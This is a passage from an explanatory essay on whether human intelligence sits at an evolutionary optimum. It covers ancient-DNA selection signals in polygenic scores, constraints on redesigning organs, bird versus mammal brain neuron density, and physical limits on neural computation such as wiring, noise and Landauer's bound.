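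| Body fat | −1.04 ± 0.13 |

The selection signals for income, test results and schooling come from many variants. The team had to remove between 449 and 1,056 of the most influential locations in the genome before the signals disappeared. Most of the rise happened before about 2,000 years ago, and the trend since then has been close to zero.

At 29 years a generation, 10,000 years is about 345 generations, so the rise of 0.74 standard deviations comes to about 0.002 per generation. A polygenic score is calculated entirely from DNA, so its heritability in the breeder's equation is practically 1, and parents must have exceeded their generation's average score by the same 0.002. People one standard deviation above average therefore had about 0.2% more surviving children, or 2.004 compared with 2 for people with an average score. Nobody could have noticed such a difference, and it is a tenth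 of the 2% advantage assumed in the calculations on drift.

If the score explained 10% of the variation in test results, a person one standard deviation higher would score about 5 IQ points higher on average, so the whole rise of 0.74 standard deviations would correspond to 3.5 points, not 11. The real genetic change could be larger, because the score misses many of the variants that matter. It could also be zero, if selection was acting on some other trait that the same variants affect.

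No test found a trend in the brain-volume score, but this is only weak evidence against an increase. Variants associated with longer schooling are only weakly associated with larger brains (the genetic correlation is 0.26), so a rise of 0.63 in the schooling score should raise the brain-volume score by about 0.16. That is little more than the standard error of these estimates.

### How well the result held up

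Polygenic scores can be biased in a way that mimics selection. If people in one part of Europe have more schooling for social reasons, any variant that is more common there will seem to raise schooling. The score then partly measures ancestry, so its average will change whenever people migrate. Controlling for relatedness should remove most of this bias, but small remaining errors across thousands of variants could add up.

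Akbari and colleagues checked for it with two other sets of effect estimates. The first came from studies of East Asians. Ancestry differs within East Asia too, but along lines that have nothing to do with those in Europe, so the errors should not match. The second came from studies of families. Each parent passes on only half of their DNA, and the half that a child receives is a matter of chance, so comparing the two halves separates what a variant does in the child (the direct effect) from what it does through the parents and the home they provide (the indirect effect). They ran these checks for schooling, which had the largest studies, and report no equivalent for intelligence tests. The table gives the probability that chance alone would produce a result as strong:

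| Source of the schooling effects | Score | Direction of effects only | Correlation with *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian studies | 0.00007 | 0.00002 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Families, direct effects | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| Families, indirect effects | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.009 |

The East Asian check is strong because schooling was the only one of 31 traits to pass all three tests after correcting for the number of traits. The family check is weak because the team tested 34 traits, and at a significance level of about 3% we would expect about one to pass by chance. Family studies are small, though, so a real effect could easily produce a result this weak. Migration within Europe is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rise in the schooling score, but it is still unclear how much of the rise reflects direct effects on the person.

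The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, welcomed the study, which agrees with his own 2007 argument that human evolution has accelerated in the last 40,000 years. His first objection was that the method assumes each variant's *s* never changes, so it misses variants that selection first favoured and then opposed. The study partly answers this by repeating the analysis in 2,000-year windows, which revealed the slowdown after 2,000 years ago. His second objection was that a polygenic score that works in modern Britain may be a poor guide to people in Bronze Age Hungary. Most variants in a score have no effect themselves but are inherited together with a nearby variant that does have one, and this association weakens over many generations and in other populations. The test that uses only the direction of effects reduces this problem but can't remove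 it.

The paper's comparison of the strength of selection between periods shows a clear Bronze Age increase for immune traits and for heart and metabolic traits, a borderline increase for behavioural traits, and none for mental and psychiatric traits. Popular accounts have gone further than these data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, an interview with Reich, lists intelligence among the traits whose gene frequencies changed most in the Bronze Age.

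### What the scores can't show

Nobody in Bronze Age Europe took an intelligence test or went to school as we know it, and the team says the ancestral trait behind the signal is unknown. They tried to narrow it down by splitting the genetic influences on schooling into a cognitive part and a non-cognitive part, which covers everything else that keeps a person in education. The attempt failed because both parts had risen by amounts too similar to tell apart.

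Selection on metabolism is a serious rival explanation. The variants associated with more schooling, higher income and better test results overlap heavily with those associated with less body fat and a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection against storing fat could have raised the cognitive scores as a side effect. Akbari and colleagues mention the "thrifty genes" idea, in which variants that store fat protected hunter-gatherers during shortages and became harmful once people farmed. If that is right, variants that improved thinking may have put hunter-gatherers at a disadvantage in lean seasons, and farming may have reduced that disadvantage. This is speculative. Early farmers' skeletons often show signs of poor nutrition, but the thrifty-genes idea could still hold if their famines were too rare for body fat to help.

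The results also don't measure differences in ability between living populations. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, a press release on the paper, states that the findings "do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier". The study followed one region over time and did not compare it with others. A gap between two populations' average polygenic scores can come from migration, from drift, or from variants that tag the right gene in one place and the wrong one in another. For example, *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, a 2024 study of more than 1,600 ancient genomes, attributes the height difference between northern and southern Europeans to different amounts of steppe ancestry rather than selection. Even a real genetic difference in scores would be tiny compared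 with the effect schooling and nutrition can have on test results within a few generations.

### Other ancient genomes

Evidence from outside Europe is more limited. Barton, Rohland and colleagues, in *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, applied the same method to 1,862 ancient people from East Eurasia. They found 40 places in the genome under selection, and report that signals for individual variants and complex traits closely match those in the west. Selection since farming began may therefore have pushed many traits in the same direction on both sides of the continent, which is another reason not to treat the western result as special to Europeans.

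Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, used a different test on 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas. They estimated each population's mix of ancestral sources and used it to predict how common the variants that raise a trait should be. A frequency far from the prediction suggests directional selection, while one closer to it than drift alone would leave it suggests stabilizing selection. They found 31 places in the genome under selection, 24 of them in Europe and none in South Asia or Africa, where they had less power to detect it. Even in Europe, they had only about a 50% chance of detecting an *s* of 2%, so they would have missed most of the cases in Akbari's list.

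Colbran and colleagues did not test any score for cognition or schooling, but their results conflict with those of Akbari and colleagues on traits that both studies tested. Akbari and colleagues report directional selection towards a lower waist-to-hip ratio, while Colbran and colleagues report strong stabilizing selection on it, in Europe as well as elsewhere, because of its effect in women. For type 2 diabetes, Colbran and colleagues found stabilizing selection in populations outside Europe, while Akbari and colleagues found a decline in the west. The difference in methods might explain these conflicts. Colbran and colleagues counted only variants with very firm links to a trait, while Akbari and colleagues' scores include many weaker ones, which add statistical power but also bring in more of the small errors that could imitate a trend. Colbran and colleagues consider it an open question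 how accurately such weak selection can be identified. Until another method finds the same rise in cognitive scores, it is sensible to treat its size as provisional.

Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, looked for a trend in stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees and before they separated from Neanderthals. These stretches make up less than 0.1% of the genome and mostly regulate other genes. In 350 American children, variants in these regions predicted language ability about as well as the rest of the genome did, and did not predict nonverbal IQ. The link to language also appeared in larger groups but was much weaker, so the results from the 350 children probably overestimate it.

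The team then calculated two scores for 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. The general cognition score rose strongly over time, in agreement with Akbari, although the two studies probably share many of the same skeletons. The score from the fast-changing regions stayed flat, and Casten and colleagues suggest that a trade-off was the reason. In modern children, the same variants are associated with better verbal learning, but also with larger heads at birth and more complications during delivery, so selection against difficult births would have opposed selection for language.

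The flat line can be explained by the small number of variants in the score, so it isn't clear evidence of a mental ability at a settled optimum. The score from these regions uses 1,763 variants, compared with about 300,000 for the rest. If selection had pushed all variants in proportion to their effects, a score's shift, measured in its own standard deviations, would be proportional to the square root of its share of the variants. The expected rise would be only about 8% of the general score's rise of 0.088, or 0.007. The measured change was −0.004, with a margin of error of about 0.02. The result does count against strong selection for language in particular, but it can't show that these variants were unaffected by a general trend.

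Ten genomes from Neanderthals and their relatives the Denisovans had general scores about three standard deviations below modern ones, but higher scores in the fast-changing regions. Neither figure measures Neanderthal ability, because the scores include only variants that differ among people alive today. They leave out every genetic change that all living humans share but Neanderthals and Denisovans lacked.

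### The twentieth-century reversal

In Iceland the trend has recently run the other way. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues at deCODE genetics calculated a schooling score for about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The average fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, because people with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. This link between scores and childbearing held even among people with the same amount of schooling, so time spent in school doesn't fully explain it.

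A fall of 0.01 per decade is about 0.03 per generation, roughly 16 times as fast as the ancient rise in the schooling score. If the fall continued, it would undo ten millennia of gains in a little over 600 years. The comparison is rough because the two scores rely on different studies, and birth patterns are unlikely to stay the same for 600 years.

Studies in other rich countries have found selection in the same direction. In 2016 Jonathan Beauchamp found that people in the United States with more genetic variants associated with schooling had fewer children, though the implied genetic change was small compared with the actual increase in schooling. In 2022 David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui examined 33 polygenic scores in about 400,000 British volunteers. People with higher scores for education, earnings and health had fewer children, mainly among the poor, the young and those without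 a partner. Among people who became parents late, the pattern reversed.

Lower fertility is a drawback only in evolutionary terms, and it depends on contraception, careers and the cost of raising children. It fits what Bostrom and colleagues call value discordance, where people want something that selection does not favour. It also shows that selection on the same variants can change direction within a few generations, so it is risky to infer ancestral conditions from modern birth rates, or modern birth rates from ancestral conditions.

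### A ceiling or a settled optimum?

If average human intelligence had been at a hard ceiling 10,000 years ago, selection could not have raised it. The rise in the scores is evidence against such a ceiling, if the scores reflect cognitive ability at all. But it adds only a little, because the spread of ability among living people already implies that the average is not at a ceiling. The rise is also not evidence for or against a higher ceiling, since a gain of a few IQ points would leave the average far below the most intelligent people.

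The evidence fits a settled optimum less well, because a population at a fixed optimum should not show a trend in one direction for thousands of years and then a faster one in the opposite direction. A moving optimum could produce both trends. Farming, denser settlements and trade may have made planning or self-control more advantageous, and we would expect the slowdown after 2,000 years ago as the population caught up. In the earlier example, a population closed half the gap to a new optimum in about 1,000 years. The ancient rise seems to have taken longer, so either the optimum kept moving or selection towards it was weaker.

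The evidence also fits an unfinished climb, but only if the climb started recently or reversed many times. At 0.002 standard deviations per generation, the score would have risen by about 22 standard deviations over the 300,000 years of our species' existence, an absurd amount. Akbari and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about single variants. If selection as strong as they measured had lasted for tens of thousands of years, there would be many variants that everyone in one region has and nobody in another does, but geneticists find only a handful. About a third of the favoured variants are also far older than they would be if selection had always favoured them.

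Genetic scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder fell as the cognitive scores rose. This is some evidence against the Algernon argument, since we might expect psychiatric scores to rise too if smarter brains came with a built-in mental drawback. But the traits that researchers study today leave out most of the ways a forager could die, such as starving in a bad winter, and a drawback of that kind could have disappeared when people's way of life changed. Ancient DNA from before farming is scarce, and Akbari and colleagues calculate that genomes from more than 8,000 years ago would add the most to the power of their tests. Those genomes would also help show whether the rise in cognitive scores began with agriculture, as a shifting optimum would suggest, or was already under way.

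## Bird brains, backward retinas and step-by-step redesign

The cognitive scores in ancient DNA rose because variants that people already carried became more common. Replacing one design with another is much harder, because natural selection can't favour a mutation for a benefit that appears only after three more mutations. It also can't take an organ out of service to rebuild it, since animals whose brains stopped working for a generation would leave no descendants. Evolution therefore modifies working parts and rarely replaces them, which is one way a species can get stuck at a local optimum.

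### A backward retina and a nerve with a detour

The rods and cones of the human eye lie at the back of the retina and point away from the light, which has to pass through layers of nerve cells to reach them. The nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and exit through a hole in it, which leaves a blind spot about as wide as ten full moons in a row. Octopuses evolved a similar eye independently, but their light-sensitive cells face forwards and they have no blind spot. The difference comes from how the eyes develop. A vertebrate retina grows out of the embryo's brain and folds into a cup, while an octopus retina grows from the skin. Every vertebrate has inherited the backward arrangement.

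The arrangement also has benefits. Rods and cones use a lot of energy and constantly replace their light-sensitive parts. Because they point backwards, they touch a layer of pigment cells that clears away the worn-out parts, recycles the pigment and passes on oxygen from a dense network of blood vessels. This tissue would block the light if it were in front of the rods and cones. In 2007 Kristian Franze and colleagues found that long cells spanning the retina guide light through the nerve layers much as optical fibres do. At the centre of gaze, the nerve cells lie off to one side, out of the light's path. Since rods in a backward retina can respond to single photons, the layout can't be very harmful. Our retinas face backwards because of their evolutionary history, but we wouldn't necessarily see better if they faced forwards.

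The recurrent laryngeal nerve is harder to defend as good design. It controls most of the muscles of the voice box, but it passes the voice box on its way down from the brain, loops under a large artery in the chest and runs back up. In fish, the equivalent nerve takes a direct route past the same artery to the gills. As necks grew longer and the heart moved down, the artery carried the loop with it. In a giraffe the detour is more than four metres long. The nerve still worked after each slight lengthening, but moving it to the other side of the artery would have meant rearranging the embryo.

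In fewer than 1% of people, the artery that the right laryngeal nerve usually loops under develops in an unusual place, and the nerve runs directly to the larynx. A direct route is therefore possible, but it may have stayed rare because the detour does little harm, or because the misplaced artery sometimes presses on the gullet and makes swallowing difficult.

### Crossing a fitness valley

A fitness valley separates two good designs when every design between them is worse than the starting point. Suppose that mutations A and B affect the same gene, and that people with one altered copy have these numbers of surviving children:

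| Mutations in the copy | Surviving children |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.00 |
| A only | 1.98 |
| B only | 1.98 |
| A and B | 2.10 |

By the earlier calculation, a one-letter mutation such as A appears about once in 15,000 generations in a population of 10,000. Each copy of A leaves 0.99 copies in the next generation on average, so before it dies out a new A mutation produces a total of

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 copies

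Mutation B has to occur in one of those 100 copies. The chance of a particular letter change in one copy is about one in 300 million, so only one A lineage in 3 million acquires B. Including the cases in which B comes first, the pair appears about once in 22 billion generations. Its 5% advantage then gives it only a 10% chance of escaping early loss. The population would take about 220 billion generations, or 6.5 trillion years, to cross the valley, which is hundreds of times the age of the universe.

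If A and B were harmless on their own, one of them would spread to everyone by chance about once in 150 million generations, and the other would follow fairly soon. That is about 1,500 times faster but would still take over 4 billion years. So a redesign that needs two particular letters is practically out of reach with or without a valley.

The valley matters more when many different pairs of mutations would work. With a thousand suitable pairs, the wait is around 9 million years if the first mutation is harmless and 6.5 billion years if it reduces fitness by 1%. The wait would also be shorter in a larger population, where more mutations occur, or if conditions changed so that the first mutation became useful for some other reason. Gene duplication, an error that gives a genome a spare copy of a gene, is another way around a valley. Mutations can then alter one copy while the other keeps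 its original function.

### Crows, parrots and crowded neurons

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, so clever birds show what a differently built brain can do. *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (Ströckens, Neves and colleagues, 2022) lists abilities that researchers have reported in corvids, the crow family, which includes ravens and jays. These abilities include reasoning about causes, planning, and using one tool to get another. Parrots have comparable abilities. *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes Alex, an African grey parrot that could count and identify objects, and cockatoos that open booby-trapped bins.

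*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports the most direct comparison with apes, based on giving eight hand-raised ravens an adapted set of primate tests. By four months of age, the ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on tests of quantity, cause and effect, and social understanding. The comparison is rough because adapting a test for a beak may make it easier or harder, and eight birds is a small sample.

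A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400, but birds fit more neurons into each gram. Researchers count neurons by grinding brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that come from neurons, and counting a sample under a microscope. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) did this for 28 species in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*. Parrots and songbirds, which include corvids, had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. Corvids and parrots also had a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that in mammals includes the cerebral cortex. A macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and a macaque's is the size of a lemon, but the macaw has more forebrain neurons, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’*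 (2016).

Ströckens and colleagues compared crows and rooks with less clever birds, including the ostrich, which has the largest brain of any bird:

| Bird | Weight of one half of the forebrain | Neurons in that half | Neurons per milligram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | 8.2 g | 282 million | about 30,000 |
| Crows and rooks | about 2.5 g | over 350 million | 100,000–200,000 |
| Pigeon and chicken | about 0.5 g | under 100 million | 100,000–200,000 |

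In the pallium, only the rooks had significantly more neurons than the ostriches, so the total there doesn't explain why crows seem so much cleverer. But corvids had twice as many neurons as ostriches in two areas that mostly combine information instead of receiving it from the senses. Ströckens and colleagues had predicted this difference, which makes it more convincing than a pattern they noticed afterwards. However, they measured only four birds of each species, and few people have tested how well ostriches solve problems.

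Neuron counts can also mislead because larger animals usually have more neurons, whether or not they are clever. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) calculates that body size explains 78–82% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals. Counts are therefore most informative for comparing animals of similar size.

Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, compared 251 species and found that birds had about 21 times as many brain neurons as reptiles of the same body weight, and mammals about 20 times as many. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has half as many brain neurons as a goldcrest, a 4.5-gram bird. The relationship between brain weight and neuron number changed substantially only four times in over 300 million years: in the ancestors of birds, of mammals, of monkeys and apes, and of a group of land birds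 that includes songbirds, parrots, owls and hawks. The last two groups ended up with much the same relationship.

Kverková and colleagues infer from these few changes that strong constraints limit how brains can evolve. That is plausible, but the analysis reported only changes in groups of more than three species, so it would miss a change in a single lineage. Changes would also be rare if most animals had no use for more neurons. For reptiles, Kverková and colleagues themselves suggest that the obstacle was food. Neurons use energy even at rest, which is a problem for a cold-blooded animal that survives by saving energy. Warm-blooded animals already eat so much that extra neurons increase their food needs by a smaller proportion. If so, reptiles were at a local optimum, and that optimum shifted for the relatives that became warm-blooded.

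### The same circuit, built twice

Birds have no layered cortex. Most of their pallium consists of clumps of neurons, which anatomists in the first half of the twentieth century took to mean that birds acted mainly on reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in bird brains and found circuits like those of the mammalian cortex, and in 1969 he concluded that both groups had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared bird and mammal embryos and found that the matching circuits grew from different regions, which suggested that they had evolved separately.

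Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 brought the two kinds of evidence together. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied a circuit in which the first station receives signals from the senses, the second combines them, and the third sends the result to other parts of the brain. At three stages of development, they injected chick embryos with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, then looked at where the marked neurons ended up and what they did.

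In the main chick circuit, the neurons that receive sensory signals form first. In the mouse cortex, the receiving neurons form after some others, and the neurons that combine signals form last. The two circuits also grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium. The region that produces the chick's circuit mostly produces parts of the smell and emotion systems in mammals. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits evolved separately and converged on a similar function. Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025) quotes one of the researchers comparing them to the wings of birds and bats.

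*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) compared gene activity in individual cells of chickens, mice and lizards. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, had a clear match in the mouse. So did the excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Most excitatory neurons elsewhere in the pallium had changed too much to match. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* also found that the DNA switches controlling inhibitory cells are similar in birds and mammals.

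Researchers still disagree about how much of the circuit is ancient. Quanta Magazine reports that the neurobiologist Maria Tosches thinks Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün, a former member of Karten's laboratory, thinks the results fit Karten's ideas better. They disagree partly about what counts as inheriting a circuit, since birds and mammals both inherited the inhibitory cells but have newer excitatory cells arranged around them.

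Tosches also says there are only a few ways to build an intelligent brain, at least among vertebrates. Similar circuits could have evolved twice because that arrangement works best, or because both lineages started with the same kinds of cells and could evolve few alternatives. The similar abilities of ravens and apes aren't evidence of a hard ceiling either, because humans far surpass both.

### Are mammals stuck with a bulkier brain?

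If parrots fit twice as many neurons into a gram as primates do, mammals may have inherited a less compact design that they can't easily leave. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared 41 species and proposed that early mammals added neurons in an expensive way, with neurons becoming larger and more thinly spread as their number grew. For most mammals, the weight of the cortex rises roughly as

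weight ∝ (number of neurons)^1.6

In rodents, a cortex with ten times as many neurons is about 40 times as heavy. In primates, it is only about ten times as heavy. Herculano-Houzel has estimated that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, would weigh 35 kilograms.

Mammals were not permanently stuck, since at least one lineage, the primates, evolved the ability to add neurons without making them much larger. Birds may do something similar. Herculano-Houzel, who also worked on the 2016 bird study, told Vanderbilt University that birds keep most neurons small and connected to their neighbours, and only a small percentage grow large enough for long connections. She wondered whether this was the original method and mammals abandoned it. Later reptile counts make that less likely, because reptiles pack their neurons much less densely than birds do.

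A human brain packed like a parrot's would hold something like 170 billion neurons. That figure assumes that a pattern seen in brains of about 20 grams continues to 1,300 grams, and no densely packed bird brain comes near that size. Ostriches don't provide a test, because they belong to an older branch of birds with sparser neurons. Long connections also take up more space in a larger brain, so the advantage of dense packing might shrink.

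Birds don't seem to need proportionately more food to support their extra neurons. *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues, 2022) reports that a pigeon's neuron uses about a third as much energy as a mammal's. If human neurons used as little, the brain would run on about 7 watts instead of 20 and save some 270 kcal a day. Von Eugen's team suggests that small cells, a warm body and the layout of the bird brain might all contribute, but they don't yet know the mechanism, according to Technology Networks' *Bird Neurons Use Three Times Less Glucose Than Mammalian Neurons*. The team measured pigeons, not crows or parrots.

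Neurons that use less energy might also do less computation. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* (2020) argues that birds lack the mammalian type of neuron that sends long fibres across the cortex, and so need more neurons to do the same computation. But some bird neurons do make long connections. A chimpanzee's cortex has perhaps 6 billion neurons and a raven's pallium little more than 1 billion, so if ravens match apes on cognitive tests, each raven neuron does at least as much as a chimpanzee neuron on average. If the tests were too easy to separate the two species, though, ravens could have a disadvantage that nobody has measured.

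Flight limits how heavy a bird's head can be, and the commentary *Bird brains* (2016) suggests that this is why birds evolved light, densely packed brains. Mammals that walk had less to gain from saving a few grams. Weak selection, rather than a fitness valley, may therefore explain why dense packing is rare in mammals.

### Do brain regions have to grow together?

Development can also limit what selection is able to change. In 1995 Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington compared the sizes of brain regions in 131 species of primates, bats and insect-eating mammals. Whole-brain size predicted the size of almost every region except those concerned with smell. They proposed that when mammals evolve larger brains, neurons form over a longer period but in the same order, so the regions that form late grow the most.

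For example, suppose the cells that produce one region double in number 10 times, and those that produce another double 20 times. If the schedule becomes a fifth longer, the first region gets two more doublings and becomes 4 times as large, while the second gets four more and becomes 16 times as large. Because the cortex forms late, it could have expanded enormously in humans even if selection favoured only some other part of the brain. The shared schedule would also make specialised improvements require more energy, since a species that needed a larger planning region would have to enlarge and feed the rest of the brain too.

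But brain regions can also evolve separately. In 2000 Robert Barton and Paul Harvey showed that regions with connected functions tend to change size together, even after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. Birds depart even further from a fixed pattern. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* (2018) reports that mammals have about 0.26 neurons in the pallium for every neuron in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The figure is 0.98 in songbirds and 1.6 in parrots. African elephants are an exception among mammals, with about 98% of their neurons in the cerebellum.

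The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on guppies, reported in 2021 by Stephanie Fong and colleagues, who bred fish for a larger or smaller forebrain relative to the rest of the brain. After four generations the forebrains differed clearly, while the other regions had hardly changed. Linked growth is therefore a common tendency that selection can break. The tendency might still slow an improvement that needs one small area of cortex to grow, since nobody has tested this by breeding animals for such a specific change.

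### Genes that enlarged the human cortex

Human DNA contains a few genes that arose by duplication after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and some of them affect how many neurons the cortex produces. One of these, *ARHGAP11B*, is an incomplete copy of an older gene and appeared about 5 million years ago. A later change to a single letter altered how cells read the copy and gave its protein a new ending. Only the changed copy multiplies the cells that produce neurons. The original gene kept working throughout, so no step along this route had to be harmful.

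In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues found that *ARHGAP11B* increased the number of these neuron-producing cells in mouse embryos. The cortex of some embryos also folded, although a mouse's cortex is normally smooth. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues gave the gene to marmosets, small monkeys whose cortex is also nearly smooth. The fetuses had a larger and more folded cortex than usual, but the researchers ended the pregnancies for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how the monkeys would have behaved. In 2021 Lei Xing and colleagues raised mice with the gene to adulthood. The mice kept their larger cortex and did better on a test of flexible memory.

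*NOTCH2NL*, a group of partial copies of another gene, seems to keep neural stem cells multiplying for longer before they become neurons. In 2018 Ian Fiddes and colleagues grew organoids, small balls of brain tissue, from human stem cells. Without *NOTCH2NL*, the cells became neurons too early and the organoids were smaller. But having several similar copies close together also makes it easier for cells to lose or repeat that stretch of chromosome by mistake. People missing the stretch often have small heads and a higher risk of schizophrenia, while an extra copy of it is associated with large heads and autism, though other genes in the stretch may contribute.

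These experiments cover early development or small animals, and a larger cortex isn't necessarily a better one. But they suggest that a few simple changes can enlarge the cortex, and guppies bred for larger brains evolved them within a few generations. So it is unlikely that human brains stopped growing because evolution couldn't reach a larger size. The energy a brain uses and the difficulty of birth are better explanations.

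A fitness valley is more plausible for the brain's layout than for its size, because changing the layout could require many connections to change together. Bird and mammal brains show that history shapes how a brain develops, but not that it kept a better brain out of our reach. To show the latter, researchers would need to identify a layout that works better at human size and find that the steps towards it lower fitness, and they have done neither. Bostrom and colleagues advise caution about such explanations, because evolution has often achieved things that engineers still can't.

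## How close the human brain is to the limits of physics

Evolution could probably have produced a larger human brain, but it might not have worked much better than the one we have. Neurons signal by letting ions (electrically charged atoms) through pores in their membranes, and physics limits how fast and reliably they can do this and how little energy they can use. The best argument that brains made of neurons face a hard ceiling combines these limits, because easing one usually makes another worse.

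### Long wires, thick wires and noisy wires

Neurons send signals to one another along fibres called axons. In an axon with fatty insulation, a signal travels at about 6 metres per second for each micrometre of the axon's diameter. Along an axon one micrometre thick, a signal takes about 20 milliseconds to cross 12 centimetres of brain.

Suppose a brain grew to eight times its volume, with eight times as many neurons. Distances and signal delays would double. Thicker axons could restore the original timing, but each would need twice the diameter and therefore four times the cross-section. With eight times as many long axons, each twice as long and four times the cross-section, the wiring would take up 64 times as much space in a brain only eight times as large.

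Across mammals, the volume of white matter, which consists mostly of long insulated axons, grows as the volume of grey matter (cell bodies and local connections) to the power of 1.23, so ten times as much grey matter comes with about 17 times as much white matter. White matter already makes up 44% of the human cortex and its wiring. *Beyond scaling* calls this disproportionate growth a "geometric trap", because the resources needed for communication grow faster than those needed for computation. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* concludes that large brains probably give up some computing power to limit their volume and energy use.

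Thinner axons would save space, but they are noisier. The pores that carry the signal sometimes open at random because of heat, and a thick axon has enough pores for these random openings to average out. In 2005 Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin calculated that in axons thinner than about 0.1 micrometres, a single pore opening by chance could set off a false signal. The average axon in mouse grey matter is only about three times that thick.

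Reducing noise and signalling faster both take energy. Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of pores, so halving the noise takes four times as many pores and roughly four times the energy to pump the ions back. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that the brain would exceed its normal energy use if its neurons averaged more than about three impulses a second. A single neuron can fire hundreds of times a second, but the brain has enough energy for only about 1% of its neurons to be very active at once.

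Douglas Fox's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) described how each obvious improvement (a larger brain, denser packing, faster signals or more connections) runs into one of these problems. Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, in *Principles of Neural Design* (2015), showed that much of the brain's layout can be explained as a way to save space and energy. For example, neurons do better to send only the information that other neurons need, as slowly as the task allows.

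These arguments suggest that further gains would require large trade-offs, but few researchers have estimated where the gains would end. In 2014, Michel Hofman estimated that a human-like brain would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 millilitres, beyond which extra wiring would make it less efficient. The estimate depends on extending trends from smaller brains, but if it is roughly right, the limit is more than two and a half times today's average volume of 1,330 millilitres. Elephants and sperm whales have brains larger than 3,500 millilitres, so neurons can at least form working brains of that size.

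The amount of energy a neuron uses isn't fixed either, since pigeon neurons use about a third as much as mammalian neurons. The limits on wiring, noise and energy are therefore better evidence for a local optimum than for a ceiling at the present human level.

### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

Physics also sets a minimum on the energy that some kinds of computing use. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer considered what happens when a device erases one bit, the smallest unit of information. Before the erasure, the device could be in either of two states, and afterwards it is always in the same one. Its entropy, or physical disorder, has therefore fallen by k_B ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much as heat:

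E = k_B T ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, Landauer's limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased. A 20-watt brain could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Sandberg gives a higher maximum, 1.6 × 10²², because he used too low a figure for the limit.

To see how far the brain is from this limit, researchers need to count what it does. One approach counts the impulses that neurons send, and another counts the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. Sandberg reports that Karlheinz Meier estimated 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving about one signal a second, while Ralph Merkle's 1989 estimate ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Dividing 20 watts by each count gives these gaps:

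| What counts as one operation | Operations a second | Energy per operation (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impulse from a neuron | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 70 billion |
| A synaptic signal (Merkle's lowest estimate) | 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 700 million |
| A synaptic signal (Meier's estimate) | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 million |
| A synaptic signal (Merkle's highest estimate) | 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 700,000 |

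The rows differ by a factor of 100,000, although they all describe the same brain using the same energy. The limit is also difficult to apply to a brain. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert warned that Landauer's principle concerns the fall in entropy at each step of a calculation, while a brain constantly takes in new information and performs many calculations at once. He thought that a rigorous version of the bound would require a large research project. A computer that never erased information would not be subject to this minimum.

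### Why the gap is smaller than it looks

Erasing a bit for the minimum energy is of little use if the result is unreliable. In a simple switch, an energy barrier keeps a bit from changing by accident, and the chance that heat will push it over the barrier is about

P(error) = e^(−E / k_B T)

where E is the height of the barrier. If the barrier were no higher than Landauer's limit, the switch would fail half the time. To fail only once in a billion tries, it needs a barrier about 30 times as high. Cells happen to get their energy in packets of about this size. Breaking down one molecule of ATP, the chemical that powers most work in cells, releases about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or a little over 30 times the limit.

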